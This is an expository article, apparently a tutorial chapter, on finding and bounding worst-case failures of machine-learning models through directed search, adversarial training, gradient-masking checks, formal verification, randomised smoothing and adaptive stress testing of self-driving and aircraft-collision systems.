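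*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends Bayesian optimisation when one evaluation takes minutes or hours and there are fewer than 20 parameters. *Generative Refinement for Low-Budget Black-Box Optimization* (2026) notes that a small number of tests is often not enough to fit a good surrogate of a complicated loss. *Improving CMA-ES Convergence Speed, Efficiency, and Reliability in Noisy Robot Optimization Problems* (2026) compares Bayesian optimisation with an improved version of CMA-ES on noisy problems, and which method was faster depended on the shape of the loss. Bayesian optimisation needed 50% to 71% less time on two simple problems, but took about six times as long on two problems where parameters interacted or local optima got in the way. On one of those harder problems, it came close to the optimum in only 42% of runs.

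Directed search can find more failures than random search even when it can test only a few inputs. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, tested a world model, which predicts what will happen after a robot's actions, on a simulated pushing task with 12,016 valid starting conditions. Each search could try 64 of them. Random search found a severe prediction failure in 10.9% of runs, and Bayesian optimisation did so in 40.6%. Their own method, which also changes one named condition at a time in the worst cases found so far, reached 54.7%, although its lead over Bayesian optimisation could be chance (p = 0.061). They found that standard methods can still be better when there are few parameters or all the parameters are of one kind.

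### A test that adapts to the model

The adversarial examiner of 2019 was an early proposal to build a whole evaluation on such a search. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares a fixed test set to a standardised exam and its own method to an interview, in which the examiner picks each question after hearing the previous answers. The examiner begins with the full range of viewing conditions instead of staying inside an ε-ball around one picture.

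Shu and colleagues rendered three-dimensional models of everyday objects and let the examiner control nine factors, including the strength of the lighting and the position of the camera. To make the test easy at the start, they chose the object in each category that the classifier recognised most confidently. AlexNet, an older image classifier, gave the right category an average probability of about 60% under random conditions. Bayesian optimisation lowered this to 44% after 100 steps and 25% after 500. An examiner trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error, had not lowered the probability by step 100 but brought it down to 2% by step 500.

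That comparison may be unfair to Bayesian optimisation. The examiner's score is the loss at the last step, not the largest loss at any step, and Bayesian optimisation keeps trying inputs whose loss is uncertain and which may turn out to be harmless. A tester should report the largest loss found.

In the most convincing experiment, Shu and colleagues trained a classifier without any views from above or below, and the failures the examiner found clustered in those two regions. Planting a known fault like this is an easy way to check that a search works.

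### Procedural Adversarial Learning

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, searched with millions of tests per model instead of hundreds. They wrote procedural generators, programs that turn a list of numbers into a rendered scene and its right answer. The numbers control features such as the layout of a room, the direction of the light or a person's posture. There is no attacker, and the model ought to handle every scene. To keep the scenes solvable, the programs place chairs and people where other objects do not hide them too much.

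The models had three kinds of task: estimating which way a curved surface faces at each pixel, marking the pixels that belong to a chair in a simple and a full version of the scene, and locating the joints of a human body.

For each task Nugent and Deng trained 25 small networks, using five training methods with five random seeds each. They then ran six searches against every network, with a million queries per search:

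- CMA-ES, with 512 scenes per round and restarts.
- TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation that searches a small region around the best point and restarts elsewhere when the region has shrunk.
- Differential evolution, which proposes a new scene by adding the scaled difference between two earlier scenes to a third.
- A genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the worst scenes found so far.
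- DIRECT-L, which divides the parameter space into ever smaller boxes and tests their centres.
- Uniform random sampling, as a baseline.

That makes 150 million queries per task. Nugent and Deng then tested each network on the worst scenes found for the other 24. A scene that breaks one network often breaks another whose own search missed it.

The table gives results for two of the training methods, averaged over five seeds. "Uniform" networks trained on scenes drawn at random from the generator, using the Muon optimizer. Simple-PAT, Nugent and Deng's method, trains on failures as it finds them.

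| Task | Parameters | Measure of error | Uniform: worst | Uniform: median | Simple-PAT: worst | Simple-PAT: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface direction | 25 | Degrees | 43.4 | 0.89 | 27 | 1.7 |
| Chair, simple scene | 13 | Cross-entropy per pixel | 4.78 | 0.0000055 | 2.16 | 0.000019 |
| Chair, full scene | 69 | Cross-entropy per pixel | 2.50 | 0.000019 | 0.87 | 0.000056 |
| Human pose | 49 | Millimetres per joint | 742 | 16 | 389 | 27 |

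On a typical scene, the uniformly trained pose network places each joint within about 16 mm of its true position, relative to the hips. On the worst scene found, the average joint is off by 742 mm, which is most of the length of a leg. The networks had trained on 5.12 million scenes from the same generator that produced the failures, so unfamiliar data does not explain them. Random sampling found much smaller errors. The worst in a million random scenes were 198 mm for pose and 8.2 degrees for surface direction, where the search had found an error of 43.4 degrees.

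A search on this scale is practical only because the scenes are simple. The pose generator draws about 320 scenes per second on one graphics card, so a million scenes take 52 minutes, plus the time to run the network. With a simulator that takes a minute per scene, generating a million scenes would take almost two years.

Nugent and Deng also searched for failures in three large models that other groups had trained on broad datasets. They ran one CMA-ES search on each model, with a million queries for each except SAM 3D Body, for which they used 100,000 because it is slow.

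- **SAM 3D Body**, which estimates human pose, had a median error of 68 mm and a worst error of 1,020 mm.
- **SAM 3**, which marks the objects named in a prompt, had a worst cross-entropy of 2.98 in the simple chair scenes and 0.79 in the full ones, against medians of 0.0017 and 0.0029. A value of 2.98 is what a model would get by giving the right answer a probability of 5% at every pixel.
- **MoGe-2**, which estimates the shape of surfaces, had a worst error of 83 degrees, or 70 degrees on sharper images.

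In the full chair scenes and the pose scenes, the failures occurred in pictures that look easy to a person. The MoGe-2 result is weaker evidence of hidden failures, because the model evidently performs poorly on these artificial surfaces in general, with a median error of about 20 degrees. None of the three models had trained on the generators' scenes, so their errors are not comparable with those of the small networks.

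### Training on the failures found

A developer can use the failures found by a search as training data. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues framed this as a min-max problem, in which the developer chooses the parameters that minimize the average of the highest loss that small changes to each input can cause. In practice, training alternates between finding a version of each image that the network handles badly and adjusting the parameters to handle it better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their network for small colour photographs reached 46% accuracy and their network for handwritten digits reached more than 89%.

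Simple-PAT applies the same idea to whole scenes. Each training step uses 256 of them.

1. Sixteen separate CMA-ES searches propose 14 scenes each, and the program adds 32 random ones.
2. The network processes all 256, and each search updates its distribution from the errors on its own scenes.
3. The same 256 scenes then serve as training data, so the search costs little extra.
4. Every 40 steps, the program restarts the weakest quarter of the searches. A search scores well if it finds large errors and is far from its nearest neighbour.

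Compared with uniform training, the worst-case error fell by a factor of 1.63 for surface direction, 2.22 and 2.87 for the two chair tasks, and 1.91 for pose, with a geometric mean of 2.11. Nugent and Deng also tried two methods that draw scenes at random and emphasise the hard ones. Tail-average (CVaR) training uses only the worst 5% of each batch, or 13 scenes in 256. Tilted training uses every scene but weights each in proportion to e^(βℓ), where ℓ is the scene's loss and β sets how strongly the weighting favours hard scenes. The geometric mean improvements, calculated from their results, were only about 1.12 for tail-average training and 1.18 for tilted training.

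This is probably because neither method can emphasise a scene it never draws. In the surface task, Nugent and Deng divided the parameter space into 262,144 equal bins and counted the training scenes in each. Simple-PAT sampled its most-visited 0.1% of bins 176 times as densely as uniform training would have.

This improvement came with higher error on ordinary scenes. The worst-case pose error fell by about 35 cm, but the median rose from 16 to 27 mm, and the median error in surface direction roughly doubled to 1.7 degrees. In the chair tasks the median error roughly tripled, but it was still equivalent to uncertainty about only a few pixels in an image of 65,536. Most users would accept this trade-off for a surgical robot, but it is less attractive for an application that needs every ordinary measurement to be precise and can tolerate an occasional wildly wrong one.

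Simple-PAT's results also varied widely between training runs. One of the first five networks for surface direction had a worst error of 44.3 degrees, about as bad as uniform training. Nugent and Deng then trained 15 more, and 2 of the 15 exceeded 40 degrees, though the median network's worst error was 24.5 degrees. On the scenes where the bad networks failed, the other Simple-PAT networks had an average error of 15.7 degrees, so the failures were specific to particular training runs, as underspecification would predict.

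Nugent and Deng leave to future work whether robustness in synthetic scenes carries over to the real world, but robotics offers some encouraging evidence. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated scenes in which robot-control models fail. A scene generator can supply the right label for a picture but not the right sequence of arm movements, so the researchers collected the rare runs in which the robot succeeded in a hard scene and trained the model to imitate them. They report that this made three models more robust to hard scenes outside their training data, and that the gains helped in the move from simulation to a physical robot.

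### Choosing parameters, optimisers and seeds

**Parameters.** Every extra parameter makes the search harder, but the search can't find failures that depend on a parameter it leaves out. Frazier's limit of about 20 parameters is a sensible guide when only a few dozen or a few hundred slow tests are possible. Nugent and Deng searched 69 parameters using a million fast tests, though with less success. On that task, the searches run directly against the uniformly trained networks found an average worst case of 1.91, and the pooled failures raised it to 2.50.

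The behaviour of the parameters can matter more than their number. In a prototype of the chair scenes, moving an object slightly also gave it a new, seemingly random colour, so neighbouring settings produced unrelated pictures. For the Simple-PAT networks in the simple scene, the searches found an average worst case of 1.13, which rose to 3.11 when scenes found against other networks were included. Nugent and Deng then gave colour its own control and made other changes so that small adjustments had small effects. The gap narrowed, with the searches finding 1.77 and scenes from other networks raising it to 2.16, even though the new version had 13 parameters instead of 11. Each parameter should control one visible property and change it gradually.

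Using one optimiser is not enough. Across 100 networks, CMA-ES found the worst case for 45, differential evolution for 23, TuRBO for 17 and the genetic algorithm for 15. DIRECT-L and random sampling found none. For quicker evaluations, Nugent and Deng recommend CMA-ES, differential evolution and the genetic algorithm, which together came within 5% of the full result for 87 of the 100 networks.

But the set that takes less compute misses the largest failures of Simple-PAT in the simple chair scene, where CMA-ES found an average worst case of only 0.072, compared with 0.383 for random sampling and 1.71 for TuRBO. Simple-PAT trains against CMA-ES, so the networks had apparently learned to handle the scenes that CMA-ES tends to reach. A tester who used only CMA-ES would have reported a worst case 30 times smaller than the pooled figure of 2.16. The test should therefore include at least one kind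 of optimiser that the developer did not use in training. Random sampling is worth keeping too, because it reveals a problem with any directed search that does worse.

Someone comparing two training methods has to train each several times with different random seeds. Nugent and Deng estimated from the spread of their surface results that, if one method's worst case were 1.5 times the other's, five seeds per method would detect the difference 33% of the time. Ten seeds would raise this to 69%, and fifteen to 84%. Someone testing one finished model does not need more training seeds, but should repeat any randomised search with different seeds, since each run may find a different failure.

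If the system's behaviour varies from run to run, the tester also has to rerun the failures. Suppose 1,000 settings all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the tester tries each one ten times. There is about an 80% chance that at least one setting fails five times or more, and a search that reports the highest rate will then report a failure rate of 50% or more. Shi and colleagues avoid this by fixing the list of failures before rerunning each one with new random seeds. They also test conditions near each failure. The average tail loss near their worst failures was 1.25, compared with at most 0.61 near control points, so these were regions of failure rather than single unlucky points.

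A search that only maximises the loss tends to find the same failure repeatedly. A developer learns little more from fifty pictures of a stop sign in low sun than from one. One remedy is to keep the searches apart, as Simple-PAT does. Another is quality-diversity search, which looks for the worst case of each kind. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a simple version called MAP-Elites. The tester divides the possible cases into a grid, for instance by time of day and distance to the sign. The program picks a stored case at random, alters it slightly and tests the result. It keeps only the worst case found so far in each cell.

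The tester must either think of the grid's features in advance or take them from the model. Zhao and colleagues recorded the activity in the robot model's last layer before it chose a movement, reduced this activity to two numbers, and used them as the axes of a 100 by 100 grid. Two scenes then count as different if the model's internal response to them differs.

Their scoring rule needs changing for a reliability test. They ran each scene four times and gave it a score of zero if all four runs failed, because such a scene offers no success to imitate. The rule would therefore discard a scene with a true failure rate of 90% about 66% of the time. A tester should keep scenes that fail every run, after checking that the task in them is possible.

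## Judging a search that finds no failure

Suppose the road-sign detector is allowed to miss at most 5% of signs in any combination of conditions, and a long search finds no combination where it misses more than 3%. The search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the detector could still miss 30% of signs in a combination the search never tried. (If the measure is accuracy, the search gives an upper bound on the worst case instead.) Finding no failure can therefore mean that the model is good or that the search was poor. To find out which, the tester can check the search itself or, for some models, prove an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

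### Models that hid their gradients

In 2018 several image classifiers looked robust because the searches against them were weak. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, 2018) retested five published defences against small pixel changes. Each pixel value could change by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and by at most 2 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

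| Defence | Images | Accuracy, earlier search | Accuracy, stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace each image with a more typical one nearby (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% or less |
| Remove the changes with a second network (denoiser) | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Resize and pad each image at random | ImageNet | 36% | 1% or less |
| Compress each image as a JPEG | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Train on the failures found (adversarial training) | CIFAR-10 | 47% | No further drop |

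JPEG compression and PixelDefend are examples of gradient masking, in which a model still has failures but following its gradient no longer leads to them. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful gradient. PixelDefend runs a long chain of calculations before classifying, and the gradient shrinks to almost zero as it passes back through them. The earlier tests avoided this problem by running the defended network on images built to fool the undefended one. Failures often carry over between networks, but they are not guaranteed to.

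A classifier can mask its gradient without changing any of its answers. For example, a classifier might read one pixel x and answer "dark" when x is below 0.5. It gives "dark" the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(0.5 − x))), where k sets how abruptly the probability changes around 0.5. In this example, "dark" is the right answer at x = 0.3 and everywhere within 0.25 of it. The slope of the cross-entropy loss at 0.3 is k(1 − p).

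- With k = 10, p is 0.88 and the slope is about 1.2. Gradient ascent moves x upwards, crosses 0.5 and finds the wrong answer at 0.55.
- With k = 1,000, 1 − p is about 10^−87 and the slope is about 10^−84. The usual 32-bit number format stores that as zero, so the search never moves.

Both classifiers are wrong at 0.55, but a tester who relied on gradient ascent would report the second as robust. In this example, the tester can easily avoid the mistake by searching on the score k(0.5 − x), from which the classifier computes the probability, because the score has the same slope everywhere.

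When no usable gradient existed, Uesato and colleagues used a method called SPSA to estimate one from the outputs. SPSA adds a random pattern of small increases and decreases to all the pixels, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and compares the two losses. Averaging over many patterns gives an approximate gradient. Because the changes have a definite size, SPSA can detect a difference in loss across a rounding step where the exact gradient is zero.

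The other two failures had different causes. The denoiser's gradient was usable, but the earlier test had not used it. Ordinary gradient ascent through the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to zero. For the randomised defence, the earlier search had built images against a fixed set of 21 resizing patterns. Uesato and colleagues drew new patterns at every step, which produced images that fooled the classifier under almost any pattern.

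Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to a search as its true worst-case loss minus the loss the search finds. With a 0-or-1 loss, the denoiser's obscurity to the earlier test was 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75. Testers can rarely compute obscurity, because it requires knowing the true worst case, but they can often guess whether it is large by asking whether the search would have detected failures if the model had them. By that reasoning, Uesato and colleagues suspected the first four defences in advance, but not adversarial training. SPSA alone was a weaker attack on the adversarially trained network than gradient ascent, leaving it at 51% accuracy rather than 47%, and it succeeded where gradient ascent had failed on only 0.2% of images.

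### Checks on the search

The simplest check is to plot the largest loss found so far against the number of tests. If the curve is still rising when the search ends, the search needs more tests. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and confirming that the model does no worse. They say that gradient searches on common image sets generally level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, while searches that use only the model's outputs may need more than 100,000 queries. Some cases have required a million gradient steps.

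A level curve does not show that the search has reached the worst case. Nugent and Deng prove that a late jump is always possible:

1. Run the search on a model whose loss is zero everywhere, and record the first T points it tests.
2. Build a second model with the same zero loss, except for a large loss in a small region that contains none of those points.
3. Run the search on the second model with the same random seed. It gets the same T zeros, so it tests the same T points, and the curve stays flat until some later test lands in the region.

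This works for any T. Several of their searches would eventually reach the true worst case, but knowing how many tests that takes requires an assumption about how smoothly the loss varies.

A finite number of tests can bound the worst case if we assume a limit on how quickly the miss rate changes. Suppose the detector's miss rate depends only on distance, from 5 to 60 metres, and changes by at most 0.02 per metre. Twelve tests, spaced 5 metres apart, leave no distance more than 2.5 metres from a test, so the true worst case is at most 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05 above the worst one found. The 0.02 limit is hard to justify, because a trained network may change its answer abruptly. With 25 parameters instead of one, testing every combination of twelve values for each would take 12^25 tests, or about 10^27.

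Comparing searches that work differently exposes weaknesses in a search that running it for longer would not. In Nugent and Deng's simple chair scenes, the box-dividing search DIRECT-L found an average worst loss of 0.010 for networks with uniform training, against 0.567 for random sampling and 4.70 for the genetic algorithm. For small pixel changes, a gradient search should nearly always beat one that uses only the model's outputs, and Carlini and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of gradient masking when the gradient search does worse. They also warn against running several nearly identical methods, because this adds little.

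The tester should compare the searches input by input, keep the worst result for each input, and average those results. If one search makes the model fail on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another makes it fail on images 51 to 100, accuracy is 50% under each search, even though the model can be made to fail on all 100.

Another check is to relax the limits until failure is certain. A search that can change an image without restriction can turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, so it should always succeed. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting accuracy against the size of the allowed change. The curve should never rise, and it should end at zero. For the road-sign detector, the tester could extend the allowed distance to a kilometre, where the sign covers too few pixels to read. If the search still reports a low miss rate, it has a fault, perhaps in the program that records the misses.

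The tester can also plant a known failure, as Shu and colleagues did, or attack a defended model with its defences removed, as Carlini and colleagues suggest. A planted failure is informative only if it is hard enough to find. Suppose the tester alters the detector to miss every sign at 40 to 42 metres and 30 to 32 degrees. That region covers 2/55 of the distances and 2/45 of the angles, or 0.16% of the combinations. A thousand random tests would hit it about 80% of the time, so finding it is little evidence that a directed search works well. A region that also required a narrow band of rain and a certain hour would be a better test, and several planted failures of different shapes are better than one.

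Passing all these checks makes a poor search less likely but does not rule it out. Carlini and colleagues say that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their own checklist.

### Proving an upper bound

Verification puts an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A program calculates limits on the output for all the allowed inputs at once, instead of trying them one at a time. The true worst case then lies between the largest loss found by the search and the proven upper bound.

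Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A very small example is

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), for x between 0.4 and 0.6.

The easiest method, interval bounds, carries a lowest and a highest value through each step.

| Step | x from 0.4 to 0.6 | x from 0.4 to 0.5 | x from 0.5 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
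| 2x − 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| ReLU(2x − 1) | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 1 − 2x | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0 |
| ReLU(1 − 2x) | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 |
| y | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

Over the whole range the bound is 0.4, but the true maximum is 0.2, at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. The bound is too high because it allows both ReLU terms to reach 0.2 at the same x, although at least one of them is zero at every x. Splitting the range at 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.2 on each half.

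Branch and bound repeats this automatically. Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.3. The program computes an upper bound on y over the whole range and gets 0.4, which neither proves nor disproves the requirement. It then splits the range and finds that y stays below 0.3 in both halves, which proves the requirement. If the limit were 0.15, neither half would pass, and the program would look for an actual violation, such as x = 0.4, where y = 0.2. The program keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a violation, and if time runs out first, it reports "unknown". It can split on the inputs, as here, or on whether each ReLU is switched on. Thirty undecided ReLUs can produce 2^30 cases, which is over a billion.

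Better bounds reduce the need to split. When z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line 0.5(z + 0.2). For the two terms of the example, this line gives upper bounds of x − 0.4 and 0.6 − x. These add up to 0.2 for every x, so the program gets the true maximum without splitting. This method, called linear bound propagation, works because it keeps each bound as a function of x.

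### Randomised smoothing

Branch and bound becomes slow for large networks. Randomised smoothing doesn't need to analyse the network's internals, but its proofs apply to a modified classifier. This classifier makes many copies of each image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, labels each copy with the original network, and returns the most common label.

A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can change only gradually. If the winning label has a share of at least p, where p is above one half, it stays the winner for every image within a distance

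R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, not the max-norm.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies of a handwritten digit get the label "7". The true share of "7" may be below 100%, but with 99.9% confidence it is at least 99.3%. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so R is about 0.62. In a 28 by 28 image, that allows a change of 0.62 in one pixel or of 0.022 in each of the 784 pixels. If 100,000 copies all get the label "7", R rises only to 0.95.

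The guarantee is probabilistic because the program estimates the vote from a sample. In this example, the chance that sampling error makes R too large is at most 0.1% for each image. More noise can increase R, but it also hides detail the network needs, so accuracy tends to fall. The user must also run the network many times for every answer.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that verifying even modestly sized networks was often computationally impractical. The best tools can now verify some much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven tools performed on 25 sets of problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

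The table gives the winner's results on seven of the sets.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice obeys stated rules across ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold everywhere in a bounded range of states | 6 | 6 | 0 |
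| Power-grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted settings stay within tolerance of physical limits | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| Generator of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | The vehicle appears at the requested distance | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and all of the pixels | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Photograph classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 137 | 38 | 25 |
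| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel | 125 | 0 | 75 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every question about the network with 138 million parameters, and some of those questions involved changes to a single pixel. It left 75 of 200 questions undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, whose internal operations are harder to bound than ReLU. The designers had also made the transformer set hard on purpose by removing the cases that a simple method could prove or a gradient search could refute.

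The winner of the competition's main track settled 2,575 of 2,699 problems, but nothing in the competition came close to verifying a large language model. One set on sentence classification supplied 1,080 of those problems, and its networks had about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model had already turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

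A search can miss many violations. SobolBox, another entrant, tests evenly spread sample points and refines the most extreme ones. On the same set of problems, it found violations in 215 of the 1,080 cases, while α,β-CROWN found them in 647. SobolBox reported that the property held in 795 cases. Its developer describes such a report as a high-confidence result, not a proof.

Programs that produce proofs can have bugs too. One test set contained 50 problems, each with a planted violation that gradient searches struggle to find. α,β-CROWN, whose developers designed the set, found all 50. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 and wrongly reported proofs for 12 others. CORA found none and reported 18 false proofs. NNV sometimes uses a statistical method with only a probabilistic guarantee. On a set of 200 photographs from CIFAR-100, it reported 190 properties as proved, but α,β-CROWN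 had counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's reported proofs were wrong. A tester who relies on a proof should also run a search, since a single valid counterexample shows that the proof is false.

Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one computer but satisfied it on another because the two rounded differently. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

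### Small pixel changes and fog

Most proofs about image classifiers cover the ε-balls around particular test images. Carlini and colleagues note that such a proof gives no guarantee for any other image, including the new ones a user cares about. Even if a tool proves that 137 of 200 test photographs keep their labels throughout their ε-balls, a guarantee for a new photograph requires a separate proof.

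The proof also covers only the kind of change that the ball contains. Suppose light fog mixes 10% of a pale grey, with brightness 0.7, into every pixel. A black pixel rises from 0 to 0.07, which is about 18 steps on the 255-step scale. The transformer proofs allow a change of only one step, so the foggy picture is far outside their range and they don't guarantee the network's answer on it.

A ball of 18 steps would include the fog, but also every other pattern of changes of that size. Uesato and colleagues' adversarially trained network already fell to 47% accuracy at 8 steps, so a proof over the larger ball would fail for most images, even if the network handled fog perfectly.

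A better approach is to make the fog itself the input. The tester puts a formula in front of the network,

new pixel = (1 − t) × old pixel + 0.7t,

and asks the tool for a proof over all t between 0 and 0.3. The range now has one dimension instead of thousands, which makes splitting much cheaper. One of the competition's sets works similarly, with an image generator that shears handwritten digits before a classifier reads them, and three tools settled all 72 of its problems. Changes of viewpoint are harder to cover. In another set, the proofs allow an indoor camera to move by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

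A proof over t would apply only to fog that matches the formula. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and scatters headlight beams, so the tester would still have to compare images made with the formula to photographs taken in fog.

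## Estimating how likely the failures are

A developer deciding whether to repair a failure or whether to release the system needs to know how often the failure will occur. The tester cannot learn this by counting the failures a search found. If a road-sign detector misses signs in 400 of the last 500 scenes of a CMA-ES search, the search has settled in a region where the detector often fails, but that region may cover a tenth of all driving or a billionth of it. To estimate the likelihood, the tester needs random draws or a model of how often each condition occurs.

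### Random tests that all pass

The chance that a system with failure probability p passes n independent trials is about e^(−np). After a clean run, the tester can rule out any p so large that a clean run would have been unlikely. If the cutoff for unlikely is 5%, then e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided n is above 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not one of 2%.

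To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million trials, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one of n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 4.7 million trials with no second failure. The tester should fix the number of trials in advance, because extending a run only after a bad result lowers the confidence below 95%.

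The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same distribution as real use, and that the tester notices every failure. For example, a million video frames from one sunny afternoon are mostly near-copies of one another, and none shows snow. The count of trials starts again when the developer retrains the model.

The classic application is to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) examined whether test drives could show that these cars cause acceptably few deaths and injuries. Traffic in the United States causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. Showing that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes around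 5.4 billion miles, because the tester must distinguish about 43 deaths from the 54 or so that human drivers would cause. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence, since it would require hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

### Adaptive stress testing

Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but nearly every run of a random simulation is an uneventful trip. A search for any crash at all may return crashes that hardly ever happen, because almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in detail and applies it to aircraft.

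The method treats the simulation as a sequential decision problem, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The agent controls the surroundings, and the system under test responds as it normally would. At each time step the agent chooses the disturbances x, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of pace, and the simulator moves to its next state s. A probability model p(x | s), built from data or expert judgement, gives the likelihood of each disturbance in that state. The aim is to maximise the probability of the whole path,

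p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T),

over all paths that end in a failure. The agent's reward has three parts:

- log p(x | s) at every step before the end;
- a constant, zero or more, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from a failure, such as the closest distance between two aircraft.

In a small example, a simulated pedestrian keeps the same pace each second with probability 0.90, speeds up with probability 0.08 and darts forward with probability 0.02. The table compares three paths of three seconds each, using the final rewards from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019). A crash has a reward of 0, and a miss has a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

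| Pedestrian's moves | Probability | Sum of logs | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pace, keep pace, keep pace | 0.9³ = 0.729 | −0.32 | Car misses by 2 m | −12,000.32 |
| Keep pace, speed up, speed up | 0.9 × 0.08² = 0.00576 | −5.16 | Crash | −5.16 |
| Keep pace, keep pace, dart | 0.9² × 0.02 = 0.0162 | −4.12 | Crash | −4.12 |

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, which increases with the product, so the most probable crash path has the highest total reward. The penalty for a miss has to be large. If the first path lost only 2 points for missing by 2 metres, its total would be −2.32, and the agent would learn to avoid crashes. The distance term speeds up the search by letting the agent learn from a near miss before it has found any crash.

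Lee and colleagues could not see inside the aircraft software, which came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. They let the agent choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step, in place of the disturbance itself. A fixed series of seeds always produces the same run, so the agent can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. Their search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of seed sequences:

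1. Starting from the beginning of the run, the program follows the seeds with the best average reward so far, plus a bonus for seeds it has rarely tried. From time to time it adds a new seed.
2. When it reaches a state outside the tree, it adds that state and finishes the run with random seeds.
3. It uses the total reward to update the averages along the path, and starts again.

The program stores the best path from any run, and the tester can replay its seeds to reproduce the failure.

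### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which a standards body accepted in 2018 as the successor to the existing collision-avoidance system, TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their height when another aircraft comes too near. The researchers counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For two-aircraft encounters, they drew the starting positions and the pilots' ordinary manoeuvres from a statistical model of US radar data. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, the first after five seconds and later ones after three.

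The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Random simulation found none at any computing budget tested. In several of the 18, the aircraft crossed in height during the five-second delay, so a pilot who had been above the other aircraft began climbing from below it. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same climb instruction. The ACAS X developers already knew about this fault, which is good evidence that the search can find real faults.

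The 18% figure can't be read as a collision rate, because the starting positions were likely to lead to a near collision and the agent then steered each encounter towards one. The likelihoods of the paths are also hard to interpret. One near collision had a probability density of 5.3 × 10^−18, but a density is a probability per unit of turn rate, climb rate and so on, so its size depends on the units. Lee and colleagues use these densities only to compare how likely the paths are. For actual rates, they cite random simulation of nearly six million encounters, in which near collisions occurred in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters when aircraft used ACAS X and 2.2 when they used TCAS.

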